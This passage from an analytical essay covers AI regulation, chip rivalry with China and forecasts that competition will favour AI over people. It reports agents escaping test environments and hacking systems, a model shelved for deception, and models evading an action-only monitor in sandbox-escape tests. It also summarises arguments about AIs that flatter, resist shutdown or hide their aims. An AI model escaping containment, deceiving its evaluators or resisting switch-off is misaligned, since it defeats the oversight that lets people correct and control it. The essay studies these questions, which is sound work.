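The Commission has used these powers slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission had opened no formal investigations by 4 December, when Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to do so, perhaps that month. It had dealt with Mythos through negotiation. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the Commission confirmed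 an agreement with Anthropic for access to the model on 1 June.

Europe can regulate AI more freely partly because most of the cost of strict rules on frontier models falls on foreign companies. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is much smaller than the American leaders. But European officials also worry about falling behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly to help European businesses compete.

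### China and the race for chips

American politicians of both parties treat AI as a contest with China. The US government's main tool has been its influence over chip supply. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Whether a chip was banned depended on how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Data exchange matters because thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, made a version with slower data exchange, called the H800, so it could keep selling to China. The United States banned the H800 too a year later.

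DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these H800s. According to its December 2024 technical report, engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip to exchange data, so that the slower links would not hold up the rest. As the theory of directed technical change predicts, a shortage of good chips made it more rewarding to find ways to use poorer ones. But every laboratory wants to save computing power, so DeepSeek might have made some of these improvements anyway. Liang, its founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

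The policy then changed direction more than once. In April 2025 Trump's administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the later rules. By August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent. Opponents and supporters of the sales both appealed to the rivalry with China. Opponents said the sales would help China catch up, while supporters said they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

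Chinese laboratories can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of a double standard for calling distillation a "malicious attack" when Chinese laboratories use American models, while regarding American laboratories' training on the world's writing as fair use.

The best Chinese models are close behind the leaders. Using general test scores, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about three months behind. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was wider in hacking alone, where downloadable models were six to seven months behind the leaders (Epoch AI, "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", October 2026).

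These figures exclude unreleased models, so the true gap between the countries may be larger or smaller. They also don't measure how much the chip controls achieved, because it is unknown how Chinese laboratories would have done without them.

The figures do help in judging claims that regulation will make the United States lose its lead. A 30-day review is long relative to a lead of about 90 days, but it delays only the release of a model, and the laboratory can keep training the next one. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 19 days but still cost it sales and may have made foreign customers doubt whether they could rely on American models. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the private intelligence firm Stratfor, warned that the new limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

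### Whether rivalry forces these policies

On one reading of these events, competition with China leaves American leaders little choice. A government that fears a stronger enemy wants its armed forces to use the best AI without limits set by a supplier. It also tries to deny the enemy good chips and dangerous models, and hesitates to slow its own companies. On the other reading, politicians choose policies because of lobbying, ideology or personal grudges, and cite China because doing so is persuasive.

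The Pentagon's original demand fits the first reading well, but the sanctions don't. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and then tried to stop the whole government from using it. If he had only wanted a supplier with fewer restrictions, he could have switched suppliers without ordering contractors to boycott Anthropic. Trump's and Hegseth's announcements attacked the company's politics, calling it "woke" and accusing it of arrogance, and neither mentioned China.

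The history of the June order also suggests that domestic politics played a part. Nothing known about China's AI changed between 21 May, when the threat from China was supposedly a reason not to sign, and 2 June, when Trump signed. He had heard from executives and a former adviser who disliked the first version. But the administration had promised not to interfere, and it began reviewing models only after Mythos appeared. The new danger from hacking seems to have persuaded officials to act, and lobbying then helped determine how far they went.

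Both readings can be partly right. Milner and Solstad's model, in which a foreign threat changes policy by strengthening one side in a domestic dispute, fits the evidence here better than either reading alone. Fear of China probably explains why no recent American administration has tried to stop the development of frontier AI. But it doesn't determine whether the government tests models before release, sells chips to China or punishes a particular company. American leaders have cited China on both sides of the first two questions and barely relied on that argument for the third.

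Changes of president provide some evidence of how much rivalry shapes policy, because they replace the leaders while the rivalry continues. Biden's limits on the best chips stayed in place for most of a year after Trump returned to office, but his safety testing rule ended within a day. Rivalry therefore seems to have had more influence on chip policy than on safety testing, at least until Trump began to approve sales. If the next president has different allies but keeps both the secret reviews and the demand for "all lawful uses", the case for rivalry will be stronger.

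Intelligence assessments from before each decision would be better evidence than speeches afterwards. If officials had raised their estimates of Chinese AI shortly before they tightened or loosened a rule, rivalry would be a likely cause. Rivalry would look more like an excuse if the estimates had stayed the same while lobbyists visited more often.

Comparing the full text of OpenAI's contract with the terms Anthropic offered would help clarify the Pentagon dispute. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". If he was right, the department got the freedom it had asked for, which would fit a military need. If the contract contains real limits like the ones Anthropic wanted, the department punished Anthropic for requesting terms it accepted from OpenAI, and competition with China can't explain the difference.

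## The forecast that competition will favour AI over people

In all the cases so far, people ran the companies and states, even when competition strongly limited their choices. Some researchers predict that competition will end this human control, because firms and armies that hand decisions to AI will beat those that keep people in charge.

The best-known version of the forecast is in Dan Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection will act on AI systems themselves as well as on the companies that make them.

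### How selection could act on AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three requirements for selection. They vary, because companies and armies want different things from them. Their traits persist, because developers adapt old models, reuse training data and imitate each other's products. And some systems spread more than others. He concludes that selection among AIs is certain and only its strength is in doubt. He expects it to be strong, partly because a new generation of AI could eventually take minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

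Hendrycks's claim about which traits will spread is more contentious. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does seeming useful, and people who train a model by rewarding answers they believe may reward flattery. An AI that a business can't easily switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. He also imagines that some companies tell their AI not to break the law, while others tell it not to get caught. The AI with the looser instruction has all the options of the other AI and a few more, so it will often earn more, and other companies will copy it.

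Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they spread the AI's information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless often counts as selfish. A spreadsheet program that replaced a room of clerks would also count, so the prediction is easier to fulfil but less alarming than it sounds.

He expects people to give up control gradually. Staff check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, managers drop the checks to save money. Later the managers replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals and let the AI spend money and hire staff. In a war, commanders who are certain of defeat without autonomous weapons might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them.

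Hendrycks thinks the history of AI already shows competition eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform much better but are much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but weaker evidence of selection, since many researchers changed methods.

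Lewontin's requirements also say nothing about the direction of change. Suppose AI agents that cut corners spread 10 per cent faster in each generation than honest ones, but developers detect and withdraw a fraction d of them. The ratio of corner-cutters to honest agents is then multiplied in each generation by:

1.1 × (1 − d)

If developers catch 5 per cent of the corner-cutting agents in each generation, the ratio of corner-cutters to other agents grows by 4.5 per cent a generation, and corner-cutters go from 1 per cent of all agents to half in about 104 generations. If developers catch 20 per cent, the ratio shrinks by 12 per cent a generation and the corner-cutters die out. The ratio stays constant if developers catch about 9 per cent. Hendrycks's forecast therefore depends on how large the corner-cutters' advantage is and how often developers catch them.

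### Breeders and wild animals

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that people decide which AI systems to copy, as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's requirements, yet it has produced many docile breeds, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Natural selection favours selfishness in wild animals because nobody chooses which ones breed. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that a domesticated AI would always be safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select the most lethal AI it could find.

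Hendrycks had anticipated this objection, arguing that breeders of AI compete with one another and so select whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would ideally choose. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power both became safer over decades of competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am.

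Flying is a favourable example because an unsafe plane endangers the airline's own customers. A company that buys an AI to negotiate for it may want one that bluffs and bullies, since the harm will fall on other people. Boudry and Friederich accept that their examples depended on regulation and liability law as well as on customers. They also accept that AI can go wrong in more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand it less well. But breeders developed crops successfully for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they occasionally produced poisonous ones.

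A breeder does have to be able to see a trait to select for or against it. Hendrycks compares a deceptive AI to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain how selection produced those aims. They are right about that, but selfish aims might arise by accident during training and then persist because nobody detects them.

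Recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI deliberately selected against bad behaviour when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved too deceptive in tests. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. If developers catch bad behaviour less often, it can spread with a smaller advantage.

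Both sides agree that if AIs escaped human control, reproduced without supervision and competed for money and computing power over many generations, they would probably become as selfish as Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich compare such an escape to a domestic animal going feral. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, predicts that once downloadable models are good enough to run capable agents, the agents will multiply according to how much computing power is available, and the companies behind private models will be unable to control these agents. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which keeps its models private, so his employer has an interest in this argument.

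A feral AI would have to obtain computers and keep them running without anyone's help. Downloadable models are not enough to make AI feral, because people still choose which ones to run. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that containment can fail, but they did not show that AIs could sustain a growing population outside containment.

### Societies that no longer need people's work

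People may lose control even if AI is not selfish. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep them running. If AI does the work instead, the systems will no longer need people, whose votes and purchases may soon count for less too.

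Workers in the United States have received around 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of that output. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. If AI becomes cheaper than human labour, the money now paid in wages goes elsewhere. Firms that insist on close human oversight then lose business to firms that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes that outcome more likely.

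Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people might remain comfortable while controlling an ever smaller part of the economy. In the severe one, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities in a very rich world.

The argument about states draws on Tilly's history of European war. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and give them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less, and would have no human police who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

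The comparison with oil states is reasonable, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969. It already had institutions that held its government to account. Today's democracies also have such institutions, but these institutions have never had to work under a government that did not need its people.

The case about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out. AI could keep such ideas in circulation without living believers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as an early sign of AI carrying culture. Although it was mostly people who made Sydney famous, articles about it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

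Trying to fix one system may put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such forecasts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their work or influence may organise against AI long before it replaces them. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity", and thinks it could redirect the technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but doubt that resistance would succeed, because companies that gained from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

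Governments can still take work back from AI. "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. The state did this even though the cars apparently drove more safely than people, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers by Waymo's own analysis. The ban was easy to impose while most Californians still drove themselves, but it would be much harder in a city where few people could drive.

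### Mechanize's case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, defend a view very close to the strong form of the claim about competition. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it decides. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but can't stop from reaching the valley floor. They conclude that AI will eventually do all human work, and that people can choose only whether to hasten this or leave it to others.

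Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is about inventions that different people made at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the Spanish and the Aztecs, whose societies had been separate for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency and tax officials when they met.

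These examples are good evidence that technology rarely depends on one inventor, but they don't show that competition led to the inventions. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry, which would explain why they invented the same process independently even if no firm or country had ever failed for lack of aluminium.

A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out inventions that people could have made but didn't. Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico made wheeled toys but no carts, and that the Maya built long paved roads without having wheeled vehicles. They had no animals suited to pulling carts, though Drago thinks carts pushed by people would still have been useful.

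Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. But the supply of computing power depended partly on how much people had already spent on AI. Drago notes that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI's first donors didn't expect a return. He believes choices like these brought advanced AI forward by decades. That is hard to verify, since others might have made similar choices soon afterwards.

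The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." A company that wants to automate all work benefits if engineers believe that refusing to help would change nothing. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, one participant recalled that the founders held similar views well before they started the company, so the business probably isn't why they hold them. Another replied that Barnett had made much the same prediction two years earlier, but with a quite different attitude towards it. Drago also has a commercial interest, because his company, Workshop Labs, is building the alternative he recommends.

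Earlier in 2025, Barnett had estimated a chance of about one in three that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to live, and about two in three that they will within 100. Mechanize still expects most people to live very well, partly because governments already redistribute a great deal of income. This reason holds only if governments keep redistributing income to people whose work they no longer need, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

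### Whether, when and in what form

A claim that a technology is inevitable might be about whether it arrives, when it arrives or what form it takes. Simultaneous invention is mainly evidence about whether it arrives. Once many people understand the prerequisites, it is very hard to stop all of them from developing it. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition to restrict its export, but encryption software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

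Barnett and colleagues accept that people can affect when a technology arrives, but treat this as unimportant. They dismiss the worldwide refusal to clone humans because cloning has been possible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. But if a refusal must last much longer than a generation to count against the theory, people can delay a technology for most of their lives without disproving it. A delay that long would matter a great deal to anyone trying to make AI safe or waiting for a cure that AI might find.

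In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller largely agrees with Mechanize that technology shapes society, but rejects its conclusion. Keller draws a comparison with the British Empire, which was bound to end eventually. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Keller thinks that speeding up AI leaves less time to prepare for it, but also that people die when useful machines such as self-driving cars are delayed.

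The same invention can also have very different effects in different places. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there than in Europe, partly because Chinese is written with thousands of characters and European alphabets have only a few dozen letters.

Much of the dispute about what form AI will take is over whether it will help workers or replace them. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum with building a robot that cleans by itself. Each room still needs a cleaner however good the vacuum is, but robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If the robots cost less than wages, hotels that use them will undercut those that don't.

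Drago replies that tools for workers may improve faster for now, because their makers have more customers and so learn faster. Governments subsidised solar power until it was cheap enough to compete, and he thinks investors and governments could do the same for AI that assists people. He warns that they must do so soon, because people who have lost their wages can't buy such tools. The risk of lock-in is a good argument for trying early, but it doesn't show that an assisted worker could compete with a machine that did the whole job better and more cheaply.

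Even if full automation is certain, its form is still partly undecided. Cleaning robots, for example, could belong to one company, to the state or to the former cleaners, and competition to build the cheapest robot doesn't determine who will own them.

### Bostrom, Alexander and a single governing power

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a much more distant future in which minds can copy and redesign themselves and compete freely. The fittest might be those that work all the time and have no interest in art, humour or play. They might not even be conscious, if unconscious machinery did the same tasks more efficiently. In a later book, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, he called such a world a "Disneyland with no children", because it would be full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

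Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, collected more familiar examples of the process in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farms use one, each earns $700. If one farmer then turns off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others have the same incentive, and if they all turn off their filters, they earn nothing again.

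Alexander thought several things had kept such competition from destroying everything people value. There are sometimes resources to spare. Human bodies have limits, so even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. Businesses and governments have to please people to some extent, and people can sometimes coordinate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI threatens most of these protections. It doesn't sleep, and organisations that run on it have less need to please anyone. People would then have to rely much more on coordination to protect what they value.

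Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the outcome he feared. Such a policy would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. The singleton could be a world government or an AI, and it could tax or forbid ways of life that would otherwise crowd out everything else. Alexander put his hope in a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

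Most races to the bottom don't need such a drastic remedy. The fish farms need only an authority that covers the lake, and the European Union can regulate any AI company that sells in Europe. Worldwide coordination becomes necessary when someone outside the agreement can conquer or outgrow those inside it. Very capable military AI might create that situation.

A singleton, or single world power, would end selection between states because there would no longer be multiple states to select from. But it would also remove a safeguard against bad government. At present a badly governed country can lose people and wealth to better ones, and its reformers can copy what works elsewhere. If a single world power became cruel or merely mistaken, its people could not flee to another country and its reformers would have no rival to learn from.

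Hendrycks proposes a looser arrangement he calls an AI Leviathan, in which many AIs and people band together to restrain any AI that tries to dominate. He admits it would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and would be catastrophic if the AIs joined forces against people. He also recommends regulation and international agreements, which carry less risk but are easier to evade.

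A statement with a more modest aim, reprinted by Clark, warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research and that society may need "the option to buy time". It adds that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. Such tools wouldn't require a world government, but the countries with the most advanced AI would need a way to check on one another.

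### What the evidence from 2026 can check

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure whether people are losing influence, including workers' share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Some data now exist on income and on the work that companies hand to AI, but there is much less on who makes the decisions.

AI can do far more paid work than it could a year ago. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the "Remote Labor Index", which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

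Laboratories are also delegating more of their own research to AI. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. But people chose those tasks, so the figures measure how much work AI can do, not how much authority it has. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, yet a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026).

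An experiment in Utah comes closest to Hendrycks's account of disappearing human checks. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI that prescribes acne treatments. A doctor approves each prescription beforehand for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. Oversight shrinks as the AI builds up a record, as Hendrycks predicted. However, the state approved the arrangement in advance and the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments, so competition did not force a worried clinic to drop its checks.

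Workers' share of income has fallen, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. International Business Times (December 2026), in "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...", reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure is not the same as the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite.)

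AI may not be the main cause. If it were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...", the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) put growth over the previous year at the low end of its two-year range. Employees' share can also fall because companies raise their profit margins or investors earn more from the data-centre boom.

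More AI work doesn't always lead to more finished products. "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. A firm that delegates more work to AI may therefore gain much less over its rivals than its programmers' activity suggests.

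These figures don't show whether companies that give AI more authority grow faster than companies that keep people in charge. Finding out would require following similar firms for several years and recording which decisions each one left to AI, how often a person could overrule it, and what happened to the firm's market share. If the firms with the least human oversight grew fastest, that would provide the evidence Hendrycks's forecast now lacks. If they grew no faster, or lost customers after serious mistakes, managers could keep people in charge without putting their firms at risk.
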